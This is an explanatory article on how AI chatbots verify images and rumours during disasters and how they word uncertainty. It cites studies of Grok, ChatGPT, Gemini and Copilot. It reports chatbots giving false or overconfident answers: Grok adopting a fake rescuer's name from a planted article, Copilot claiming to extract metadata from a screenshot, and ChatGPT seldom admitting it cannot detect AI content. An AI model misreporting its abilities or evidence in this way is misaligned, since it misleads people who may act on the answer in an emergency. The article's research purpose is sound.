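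When investigators find no earlier copies of a picture, they can try geolocation, which means using visible details to work out where it was taken. Chatbots can help by recognizing unfamiliar plants, building styles or blurred signs. In tests by the investigative group Bellingcat, several OpenAI models beat Google Lens at geolocation. But a correct location doesn't establish the date, and a picture of a flooded street may show an earlier flood in the same place. To check the date, someone has to compare the picture with dated images, weather records or other witnesses' footage.

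Provenance data, which is information about a file's origin, can sometimes establish a picture's date directly. It can include the time and place that a camera stores in a photograph, or a mark that an AI image generator adds. Screenshots don't keep the camera's record, so it is often missing from pictures shared online. Copilot nevertheless claimed to have extracted such data from a screenshot of an earthquake photograph from Myanmar, and credited the picture to "John Smith" in Moscow.

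The marks that AI generators add to their output are useful only if they are still there and the chatbot checks for them. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) made 20 videos of false claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which adds a moving logo. They showed the videos to three chatbots with the logo and again after removing it with free software, asking each time whether the video was real and whether AI had made it.

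| Chatbot | Failed with the logo | Failed without the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

In one failure, Grok mistook the logo for the name of a broadcaster, "Sora News". Chomnalez and Marchl counted refusals to answer as failures, so the figures include some replies that did not endorse a fake. But the chatbots seldom said they could not tell. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, yet ChatGPT disclosed this in only 2.5% of the tests.

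Gemini identified all five images that the testers had made with Google's own generator, even with the visible mark removed. Google also adds an invisible mark called SynthID, which the Gemini app can check for. However, AFP (2025) reported that Gemini had called a protest picture genuine although Google's AI had made it. Finding SynthID is strong evidence that AI was involved, but a picture without it may still come from another company's generator.

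### The rescuer at Bondi Beach

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A video showed a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of the gunmen. Major news organizations and the Sydney authorities verified the video, according to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*.

AAP's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* reports that within hours, social media users were claiming the rescuer's real name was Edward Crabtree. EBU Spotlight traced the name to an article on The Daily, a fake news site posing as a national Australian outlet. The article carried the byline of a supposed senior crime reporter.

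Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting* reports that Grok first answered correctly when a user asked for the rescuer's real name, but switched to Crabtree after a second user gave it the text of the fake article. It later gave the false name to other people, including someone asking about creating a children's book. Its answers gradually improved as users corrected it, though the false name still appeared occasionally.

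A check of the website's history would have raised suspicion immediately. Its domain registration dated from the day of the attack, and only one other article on the site was accessible. Looking for any disagreement between sources would have been less useful, because genuine reports also differed on small points. EBU Spotlight calls al Ahmed a fruit shop owner, while Information Age calls him a tobacconist.

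Grok also misidentified images of the attack. AFP found a reply in which Grok described the rescue video as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, possibly to trim it, and suggested that it might be staged. In another reply, Grok misidentified al Ahmed in a picture as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas. It also said footage of the attack showed Cyclone Alfred, a storm from earlier that year, and corrected itself only after a user challenged it.

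In the worst of these errors, Grok labeled a real photograph of a survivor with blood on his face "staged" or "fake". People were sharing the photograph and calling him a "crisis actor", someone who pretends to be a victim, and users circulated Grok's reply to cast doubt on the picture. Others shared an AI-generated image of someone putting red paint on his face. To answer correctly about both pictures, Grok had to identify the first as real and the second as fake, so a general suspicion of dramatic images would not have been enough.

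### One airport video, 312 answers

DFRLab, a research group that tracks disinformation, measured how often Grok made one particular mistake in posts about the war between Israel and Iran. Grok published roughly 450,000 posts on X between June 12 and 15, 2025, and the study covered the about 130,000 that a language model had classed as related to the conflict. Almost half of these dealt with misinformation and verification.

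One AI-generated video appeared to show Tel Aviv's airport in ruins and drew more than 6.8 million views. The person who posted it insisted it was real and invited people to check with Grok. Users tagged Grok 353 times, and it replied 312 times.

Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's replies said that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% said the damage was real but at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute. It also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

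With replies this inconsistent, a user who wants a particular answer can keep asking. If each reply has a 31% chance of confirming the fake, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of three does so is:

1 − 0.69³ = 67%

The user could then share the confirmation without mentioning the other two replies.

Grok also told users several times that an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv seemed real, citing CBS News, *Newsweek* and CNN. Those outlets had correctly reported Iranian strikes on Israel, but their reports did not show that this footage was authentic. A fake video also does not show that there were no strikes, so a chatbot needs to give separate answers about the event and the video.

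Grok was much more consistent about a written rumor, a post claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In all of the more than 170 replies that DFRLab checked, Grok said it could not verify the claim. The study did not score all 130,000 posts for accuracy, so the 31% figure applies only to the airport video.

### Rejecting real pictures

The Sora test used only fakes, so it could not show whether chatbots also reject real pictures. In the Tow Center test, all ten photographs were real, but each chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated, and one OpenAI model did so for six.

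*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on both kinds of error, using 377 pictures of situations that the evidence supports and 1,150 of situations that it refutes. The test was whether the scene matched the facts, regardless of how the picture was made, so an AI-generated picture of a real event could count as supported. Some models judged from the picture alone, while others could also search the web, run reverse image searches and compare the picture with other pictures.

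| Model | Accepted supported pictures | Rejected refuted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V, picture alone | 95% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, picture alone | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5, picture alone | 80% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 84% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, picture alone | 72% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with tools | 84% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, picture alone | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 30% | 95% |

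GLM-4.6V labeled almost every picture as supported, while Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled very few that way. Because the test has three times as many refuted pictures as supported ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more correct verdicts overall than GPT-5.5 when both judged from the picture alone (80% against 74%). It could still be a much worse choice for someone checking pictures of a disaster, because it may reject many of the supported ones.

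Suppose people submit 1,000 pictures after an earthquake, and 700 of them show something that really happened. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 with tools would reject about 330 pictures, a third of them true. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools would reject about 777, 63% of them true, but it would accept only about 15 of the 300 false pictures, compared with 83 for GPT-5.5.

The tools improved the explanations much more than the verdicts. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that met the researchers' strict standard for supporting evidence rose from 4% when it judged from the picture alone to 50% when it used tools. A user who can see the evidence has some chance of catching a wrong verdict. But the test gave the models time to investigate and used pictures with documented facts behind them, and neither is guaranteed in the first hour of a disaster.

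Specialized detection software also makes mistakes. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, ran 15 authentic photographs connected to the 2026 Iran war through five detectors. In 10 of the 75 results, a detector labeled a real photograph AI-generated. ScamAI made six of these errors. Sightengine made none, but it detected only five of 15 versions that the testers had altered with AI to change their meaning.

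The testers also used AI to improve the lighting and blur the background of each photograph. The detectors flagged between 27% and 93% of these versions as AI-generated, although the edits did not change the events shown. A real photograph of a flooded road could therefore get the same label as a fabricated one if someone used AI to brighten it before posting.

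## How to word an answer when the facts are unsettled

Suppose someone living below a dam asks a chatbot whether the dam has failed. The chatbot's search works and the photographs it finds are genuine, but they don't answer the question because nobody has gone to check the dam. The chatbot has to explain what isn't known, and its wording may determine whether the person leaves the house.

### Three meanings of "unconfirmed"

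The usual solution is a hedge, a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "unconfirmed" or "early reports say". The same hedge can cover three different situations.

| Situation | A clearer sentence | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | "The operator has sent an inspector, who has not reported back." | Take precautions and wait for the inspector |
| The chatbot has found nothing | "I found no statement from the operator, but there may be one." | Call the county or check its alert page |
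| Sources conflict | "A resident says the dam has broken. The sheriff says it is holding." | Consider who was in a position to see |

"Nobody knows yet" is the strongest of these statements, and a search that finds nothing does not support it. Some searches in the BBC test returned nothing useful even though the BBC had already published the answer. A chatbot should therefore say that nobody knows only if it has found a statement from someone who would know, such as the dam's operator, that the matter is still open.

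Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, make a similar division for health agencies, separating gaps in knowledge, disagreement among people or data, and numerical uncertainty such as a margin of error. In the studies they review, admitting a gap usually did little harm to trust, but disagreement often reduced it. People who read conflicting reports about whether red meat causes cancer trusted scientists less than people who read consistent ones. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people found sources less credible when experts contradicted one another than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain.

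A company that wants people to trust its chatbot has a reason to prefer "it's unclear" even when sources conflict. In an emergency, that wording would hide useful information. If a resident and the sheriff disagree about the state of a dam, the resident may be standing beside it while the sheriff is 20 miles away, and a reader who knows the valley may be able to judge between them.

### Calibration and abstention

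A chatbot is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it calls 100 rumors "90% likely" and only 70 prove true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Good calibration alone does not make an answer useful. In Zubiaga and colleagues' Twitter data, 70% of the rumors that were eventually settled proved true. A chatbot that called each of those rumors "70% likely" at the start would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped anyone judge which rumors were more likely to be true. Suppose another chatbot calls 60 out of 100 rumors "90% likely" and the other 40 "40% likely". If 54 of the 60 and 16 of the 40 prove true, this chatbot is just as well calibrated and far more informative.

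A calibrated estimate also goes out of date. By the earlier rough estimate, the 70% falls to 28% for a rumor that is still unresolved after six hours, so a chatbot that kept using 70% would be badly overconfident.

Whether a chatbot should abstain, giving no verdict at all, depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that a right verdict is worth 1 unit to the user, a wrong one costs 4, and no verdict is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the verdict is right, giving one makes sense when:

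p − 4 × (1 − p) > 0, or p > 80%

By the earlier estimate, a new rumor is 70% likely to be true, so the chatbot should abstain. After six hours the rumor is 72% likely to be false, which is still not enough to call it false. After 12 hours it is 94% likely to be false, and the chatbot can say so. The estimate leaves out rumors that nobody ever settled, so the chatbot could need to wait longer.

Declining to answer also has drawbacks. Shibutani's account suggests that people who get no answer will turn to informal talk, and a chatbot that never committed itself would fail to confirm true warnings. But a chatbot can give advice without giving a verdict. For example, if it cannot tell whether a dam has failed, it can still tell people below the dam to move uphill.

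### Hedged posts still carry rumors

People on social media hedged long before chatbots did, and their hedges did little to stop rumors. *Could This Be True?* (Starbird, Spiro and colleagues, 2016) examined six rumors from the Boston Marathon bombings and the Sydney siege. Three trained coders marked whether each distinct tweet expressed uncertainty.

| Rumor | Outcome | Tweets | Expressed uncertainty |
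|---|---|---|---|
| A man was about to propose to a woman whom the Boston bombs killed | False | 3,146 | 2% |
| The US government staged the Boston bombing | False | 3,568 | 43% |
| The missing student Sunil Tripathi was a Boston suspect | False | 27,934 | 12% |
| The radio host Ray Hadley had spoken to a Sydney hostage | True | 2,679 | 23% |
| Police were raiding homes in Lakemba | False | 1,338 | 11% |
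| The Sydney gunman was wearing a bomb | False | 2,583 | 23% |

The amount of hedging around a rumor is a poor guide to whether it is true. The true story about Hadley and the false one about the bomb drew the same share of doubt, and the invented marriage proposal drew almost none.

The researchers sorted the uncertain tweets into two broad groups, which can overlap. "Shields" protect the writer if a claim turns out to be false. Some shift responsibility to a source, which may be named ("police said"), unnamed ("reports state") or implied ("apparently"). Others weaken the claim itself, either personally ("I think") or impersonally ("possibly", "unconfirmed"). "Milling" means trying to figure out what happened, such as by proposing theories, questioning a source or admitting that nobody knows.

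Many tweets that expressed uncertainty about a rumor still passed it on. During the first hour-long wave of the bomb rumor in Sydney, 61% of the tweets expressed uncertainty and only 2.5% denied the rumor. The hedged wording often came from news accounts, one of which said that the gunman's backpack and vest were "likely a bomb". Leading questions had a similar effect, suggesting an answer without asserting it. Across all six rumors, 34% of uncertain tweets asked a leading question, such as whether Tripathi was a bombing suspect.

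A writer can also hedge the wrong part of a sentence. An Australian news account tweeted that raids were under way in Lakemba and that it was "unknown" whether they were related to the siege. There were no raids, but the account stated them as fact and expressed doubt only about the connection. Retweets of it made up 70 of the 77 uncertain tweets that affirmed the rumor.

Hedges also disappear as a story spreads. Starbird and colleagues calculated that 72% of the tweets about Tripathi expressed uncertainty before someone tweeted that police had named him over the radio (their raw counts, 529 of 780, give 68%). Afterward, only 13% did. The hedged early tweets had kept the story circulating for hours until someone stated it as fact.

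These percentages depend heavily on what counts as uncertainty. In a short earlier paper, *Expressed Uncertainty and Denials as Signals of Online Rumoring*, Starbird, Spiro and colleagues (2015) found uncertainty in only 6 Lakemba tweets, compared with 143 in the later paper. Both studies also counted posts rather than measuring beliefs, so they cannot show how readers interpreted the hedges.

### How readers respond when a chatbot hedges

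Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they wanted. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. One group saw answers without hedges. In two other groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but").

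| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedge significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People who never saw the AI's answers were the most accurate, because the AI was wrong half the time and hedging only partly reduced the harm from its errors.

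These figures show roughly how accurate a chatbot must be for answering to be better than abstaining. Compared with having no AI, a plain answer raised accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. Plain answers therefore help overall only if the AI is right at least 31.7 ÷ (10.6 + 31.7), or 75%, of the time. In the group that saw first-person hedges, the break-even point falls to about 58%. Hedging therefore lets a less accurate chatbot be useful, but below some level of accuracy, not answering is still better. The threshold would probably be lower in a disaster, because these participants could find good medical pages on their own, while someone asking about a dam may find only rumors.

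The phrasing also changed how people explained the AI's uncertainty. Among those who saw "I'm not sure", 20.7% attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. This suggests that a chatbot can use the first person to signal that its own search failed, and should save "it is not known" for cases where nobody knows.

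Companies may still resist the first-person hedge because it reduced how much people wanted to use the system, from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. The impersonal hedge did not reduce it.

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when hedges appeared only on an AI's wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right answers barely changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 landed on right answers, and the changes in acceptance were not significant. To hedge usefully, an AI has to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and that is hard when the evidence is an hour old.

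The wording of an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of the time with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% of the time with "I'm completely sure it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. Still, 94 people in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) also ranked such phrases in a consistent order overall. Readers can tell strong wording from weak wording, though they may not agree on the probability each conveys.

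Labels placed beneath an answer seem to have much less effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some versions expressed high or low confidence through a label, a percentage or the wording. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Both ratings were on the "accurate" side of the scale, even though half of the answers were wrong.

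People also disagree about what "85% confident" means. In eight interviews by the same team, some people took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One person thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to. During a flood, that misunderstanding could make showing a confidence score worse than showing none.

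The experiment also found that participants' trust rose by 0.45 points after they learned an answer was right and fell by 1.42 points after they learned it was wrong. Trust fell further when the chatbot had seemed highly confident.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that where a chatbot's response is marked as uncertain affects how confident people are in their own final answers. Marking the whole response lowered their confidence by 0.23 standard deviations, and marking particular relationships stated in the response lowered it by 0.40. Marking individual words had no significant effect. A chatbot should probably attach its doubt to a complete claim, such as "the dam has failed", rather than scatter "possibly" through the paragraph.

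Adding text to a hedged answer can make the hedge less effective. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Words or numbers?

Officials often worry that admitting doubt will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants. People read short news-style texts about figures such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some saw a range around it, and others saw a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

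Across the experiments, the sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, while the range reduced it by only 0.15. Trust in the people who produced the number fell by 0.21 with the sentence and hardly changed with the range. The word "estimated" alone did not make people see the number as more uncertain. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not significantly reduce trust.

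*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for COVID-19 figures. In this later experiment with 10,519 people, giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

A chatbot reporting on a disaster can give a range when the unknown is a quantity. "Between 8 and 14 people are missing, according to the fire service" is better than "about 11 people are reportedly missing". But a dam has either failed or not, so there is no range to give, and inventing a percentage would make a guess look like a measurement. The chatbot can instead say what information is still missing, such as the findings of an inspector due at 4:30.

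The stronger argument for admitting doubt is that it can limit the loss of trust when an estimate later proves wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in Britain to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read a confident statement that it was 60% effective. The other half read that it was 50–70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. Then they read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective. Trust fell in both groups, but it was 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had read the confident version.

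The two announcements differed in several ways, so the range alone may not explain the result. A hypothetical vaccine is also less frightening than a real flood. But early disaster figures nearly always change, as the earthquake's magnitude did in the Hawaii tsunami bulletins. A chatbot that presents an early figure as uncertain can more easily correct it later.

### "Be first, be right, be credible"

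Emergency officials have faced this problem for much longer than chatbot companies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a manual on crisis and emergency risk communication, which first appeared in 2002 according to *CERC Core* (Waters, 2018), a set of CDC training slides. The cover of CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Basic Quick Guide* (2008) has the slogan "Be first. Be right. Be credible."

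Being first matters because people often keep preferring the source that reached them first, according to *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*, a summary by the European project ASSET. Being right establishes credibility, which also requires honesty.

Speed and accuracy conflict. Urayasu's city hall denied a rumor of contaminated rain only after the rumor had spread widely, while WestJet denied a hijacking before it had confirmation. WestJet was right, but an airline that always denied hijackings before it had confirmation would eventually deny a real one.

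The manual eases the conflict between being first and being right by allowing an accurate statement to cover what officials know, what they do not know and what they are doing to find out. A fire chief can be both first and right by saying within minutes that a factory is burning, that nobody has tested the smoke and that a testing crew is on its way.

A chatbot can borrow the format, but it can't send a crew as the fire chief can. It can only report that someone else has sent one. A chatbot can easily be first, but if its first answer is wrong, people may still come to prefer it. "Be right" should therefore limit "be first" for a chatbot. It should describe the state of the evidence immediately but wait to answer the question about the dam.

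A chatbot can also lose credibility by correctly updating its answer. If it says at 3:00 that nobody knows whether the dam is intact and at 3:20 that it is, some users will think the first answer was wrong. Gretton and Mastroianni describe research on changing COVID-19 guidance in which experts kept more credibility if people had read beforehand that change was normal and a sign of progress. A chatbot can easily prepare users for a change by saying when it expects to know more.

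### When 95% certainty is not enough

The rule used earlier for a broken levee also shows how reliable an all-clear has to be. Suppose a family in an area under an evacuation warning would lose 1 unit in trouble and expense by leaving, and 200 units by being caught in the flood. They should leave if the chance of being caught is above 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%.

Now a chatbot finds a report that officials have canceled the warning. Suppose that 95% of reports like this are correct, that there is no danger if the cancellation is real, and that staying while a warning is in force carries a 20% chance of harm. The remaining risk is:

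5% × 20% = 1%

This is twice the threshold, so the family should still leave. Staying has an expected loss of 1% × 200 = 2 units, compared with 1 unit for leaving. A chatbot that reported the cancellation as fact would give bad advice, even though it would be right about the cancellation 19 times out of 20.

The all-clear is good enough when the remaining risk is below 0.5%, which requires the report to be more than 97.5% likely to be true. By the same numbers, a report that officials have *issued* a warning justifies leaving if it has more than a 2.5% chance of being true, because 2.5% × 20% is 0.5%.

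The extra certainty that an all-clear needs may not be hard to get. At 95%, the odds that the cancellation is real are 19 to 1, and the family needs 39 to 1. One more independent report would be enough if it were slightly more than twice as likely to appear when the cancellation is real as when it is false. An even better option is to check the page of the agency that issued the warning, which would have exposed Grok's false all-clear during the Hawaii tsunami.

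The result depends on the assumed harms. If leaving caused 3 units of harm, as it might for someone moving a sick relative, the threshold would be 1.5%, and staying would be the better choice. A chatbot rarely knows such details, so it should state the risk and let people with special circumstances decide for themselves.

A serious objection to leaning toward caution is that people who leave for nothing several times may stop leaving. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States from 1986 to 2004. After controlling for other causes, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more expected deaths. This is a correlation, and people are usually told to take shelter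 from a tornado rather than drive away.

In the evacuation example, leaving saves a family an expected 1 unit when the risk is 1%, and 39 units during a full warning, when the risk is 20%. If a needless trip made even 3 families in 100 ignore the next full warning, the expected loss would be 3% × 39 = 1.17 units per family, more than the first trip had saved.

This is a good argument against telling people to flee whenever an alarming post appears, but a much weaker one for repeating doubtful all-clears. The official warning is already in force, so a chatbot that waits for the issuing agency to cancel it adds no new alarm. The difference in standards should therefore remain, but when a chatbot recommends a precaution because of a rumor, it should say that the rumor is the reason. People who know they left because of an unverified report may be less likely to blame the official warning system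 if nothing happens.

### What developers tell their chatbots

The most detailed rules that developers have published about uncertainty are in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. The 2025 versions say a model should express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. They rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

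The order is sensible, but which outcome an answer will produce isn't known when the model writes it. The choice of wording therefore depends on how much worse each outcome is than the others, which varies with the question. A hedged but wrong "the warning has probably been canceled" could do far more harm than no answer, while a hedged but wrong "the dam may have failed" might only lead someone to walk a short way uphill unnecessarily.

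The same rules discourage models from using stock disclaimers, and from giving percentages unless the user asks or the context calls for them. Both restrictions suit emergencies fairly well, since people interpret confidence scores so differently.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It should also generally avoid deliberate vagueness, though it may openly decline to answer. These general principles support saying "I found no statement from the operator" instead of "the situation is unclear".

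xAI's published instructions for Grok on X, as of May 2025, told it to be extremely skeptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. This concerns which sources to doubt rather than how to express doubt. It could help when an official figure is wrong, but it is risky when the authority is a tsunami warning center and the alternative is a stream of posts.

None of these rules sets a different standard of evidence for an all-clear than for a warning. A separate standard could follow from the general advice about high stakes, but a company that wanted consistent behavior would do better to write it down.

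### An answer about the dam

Here is how a chatbot might answer someone who asks whether a dam has failed. The dam and its details are invented.

> As of 4:10 p.m., nobody has confirmed whether Cedar Dam has failed, so if you are on low ground below it, move uphill now. The operator told county radio at 4:02 that an inspector was on the way. The only report of a failure that I found is a resident's post from 3:52, which three other accounts have copied. The county's flood warning is still in force. Check the county alert page at 4:30, and don't return until the county says it is safe.

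The first sentence gives the *status*. It can say that nobody has confirmed the failure because the operator's statement supports that wording. Without that statement, the chatbot should write only that it has found no confirmation. The sentence questions whether the failure happened, while the Australian tweet questioned everything about the Lakemba raids except whether they were happening.

The *sources* are specific enough to check. Readers learn that the four posts rely on one witness, which the phrase "multiple reports" would have hidden. Links would help, but they are not proof. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that, in experiments, citations can raise trust even when they support an answer poorly.

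The *times* show readers how old each piece of evidence is. Someone who sees the answer at 6:00 will know that the inspector has probably reported by then. The time of the whole answer comes first because an old copy is most likely to mislead readers if that time is missing.

People can take the *safe action* before the rumor is settled. Walking uphill takes little effort, and the official flood warning already gives people a reason to do it. The advice covers only people on low ground below the dam, which limits the number of needless trips. Some evidence suggests that such advice can also increase trust. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a Canadian study of a fictional microbe in tap water, in which people trusted the government marginally more when it called the microbe a potential risk and recommended precautions.

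The answer also includes when and where to check again. With only "Stay tuned for updates," people would have to search through the same rumors again. The final instruction is to wait for the county's announcement before going home, rather than rely on another post.

A common objection is that people stop noticing hedges they see all the time. This is plausible, since a warning on every answer can't help anyone tell good answers from bad ones. But Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeated expressions of uncertainty affect trust over time, and the chatbot experiments described here were short. The best protection is to hedge only the claims that are in doubt. The answer about the dam, for example, states the flood warning as fact because the county issued it, and hedges only the claim that the dam failed.

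Another objection is that a screenshot can leave out the hedge. Someone could crop the answer to "Cedar Dam has failed", just as people repeated the accusation against Tripathi without the doubts about it. Wording can't stop a person who is determined to mislead others, but it can protect against careless sharing, which is why the opening sentence contains the time, the doubt and the advice. If a chatbot put "Reports say Cedar Dam has failed" at the top and its caveats at the bottom, the easiest screenshot to take would be a misleading one.

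## How corrections reach a chatbot's answers

Suppose the inspector reaches Cedar Dam at 4:25 p.m. and finds it intact. Someone who asks the chatbot at 4:30 should get a different answer from someone who asked at 4:10. That will happen only if the finding reaches the web, the search index and then the model. Even then, the person who asked at 4:10 still has the old answer.

### Five steps from the dam to the answer

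| Step | At Cedar Dam | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone establishes the fact | The inspector examines the dam | Nobody can get there |
| Someone publishes it | The operator posts a statement | The operator tells only local radio |
| A crawler collects the page | A search company's software copies the statement | The site blocks the crawler, or the crawler has not come back since the update |
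| The search ranks the page | The statement appears near the top of the results | Older pages about the supposed failure rank higher |
| The model uses the page | The answer reports that the dam is intact | The model combines the statement with older reports or relies on its training |

The first step often depends on very few people. An agency can inspect a dam, but fact-checkers are often the ones who work out where a misleading video came from. Of the 141 organizations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

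A correction can also take time after the facts are known. In August 2024, five US secretaries of state complained that Grok had repeated false election information for 10 days before the error was corrected, according to Fortune (2024). State officials know their own election rules, so the delay cannot have come from having to establish the facts.

Even widely published facts can get lost at the last two steps. Tech Brew reports that the European Broadcasting Union's 2025 study found chatbots struggled to keep up with the change of pope. The study also found that they had particular trouble with breaking stories, even after those stories had stopped developing.

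### Publishers that block AI crawlers

A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific programs not to access its pages, though compliance is voluntary. Some of these programs collect text for training models, while others fetch pages when a user asks a question. According to Search Engine Journal, blocking the second kind can keep a site's correction out of a chatbot's answer, even if the model was trained on that site.

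Many large news sites block both the crawlers that collect AI training data and those that fetch pages for live answers. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) describes an analysis of almost 100 leading British and American sites, in which 79% blocked the first kind and 71% blocked the second. The BBC, AP News, Sky News and NBC News blocked every AI crawler in the analysis. Smaller sites probably block less. In *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a wider count by the news standards body IPTC, the most frequently blocked crawler was blocked by 41% of sites.

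Misinformation sites are much more open to AI crawlers than reputable news sites are. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

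The 60% figure overstates the problem for live answers because it includes sites that block only training crawlers. Between 40% and 50% of reputable sites blocked ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, compared with less than 5% of misinformation sites. A chatbot that obeys these files could therefore read a false story but be unable to open the article that corrects it.

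A chatbot that can't open a news site may find the correction on another site, but copies of a story can be less reliable than the original. In an early test of eight AI search tools, the Columbia Journalism Review found that they cited syndicated and copied versions of articles. If a newspaper corrects its story but a copy on another site keeps the mistake, a chatbot that can open only the copy will repeat it. Users may not be able to tell that this has happened. The magazine also asked ChatGPT to identify 200 quotations, 40 of them from publishers that had blocked its search crawler, and found that it rarely indicated when it couldn't answer.

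Publishers have a serious reason to block chatbots, because they need readers to visit their sites and chatbots send few. An executive at the *Telegraph* told the analysts that there was "almost no value exchange". If newsrooms lose the income that pays for reporting, fewer people will establish the facts in the next disaster. A publisher could still keep blocking chatbots from most of its work but open its emergency coverage and corrections to live search.

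Fact-checkers have less reason to block AI crawlers, because almost all of them publish without a paywall. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 62.8% did not block the crawlers, 14.6% did, and 22.6% did not know. Some of those who did not know may be blocking chatbots from their corrections without realizing it.

### Full Fact's before-and-after test

In February 2026 the British charity Full Fact began measuring how its corrections affected chatbots' answers. While writing a fact-check, a reporter drafted a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim, then put it to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three versions of Gemini just before publication. Full Fact asked the question again after publication.

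It counted 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 of them before publication and 6 after. Each entry covers one claim, and often several chatbots got the same claim wrong. Counting every chatbot separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication:

| Model | Wrong before publication | Listed as still wrong afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 23 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
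| ChatGPT 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |

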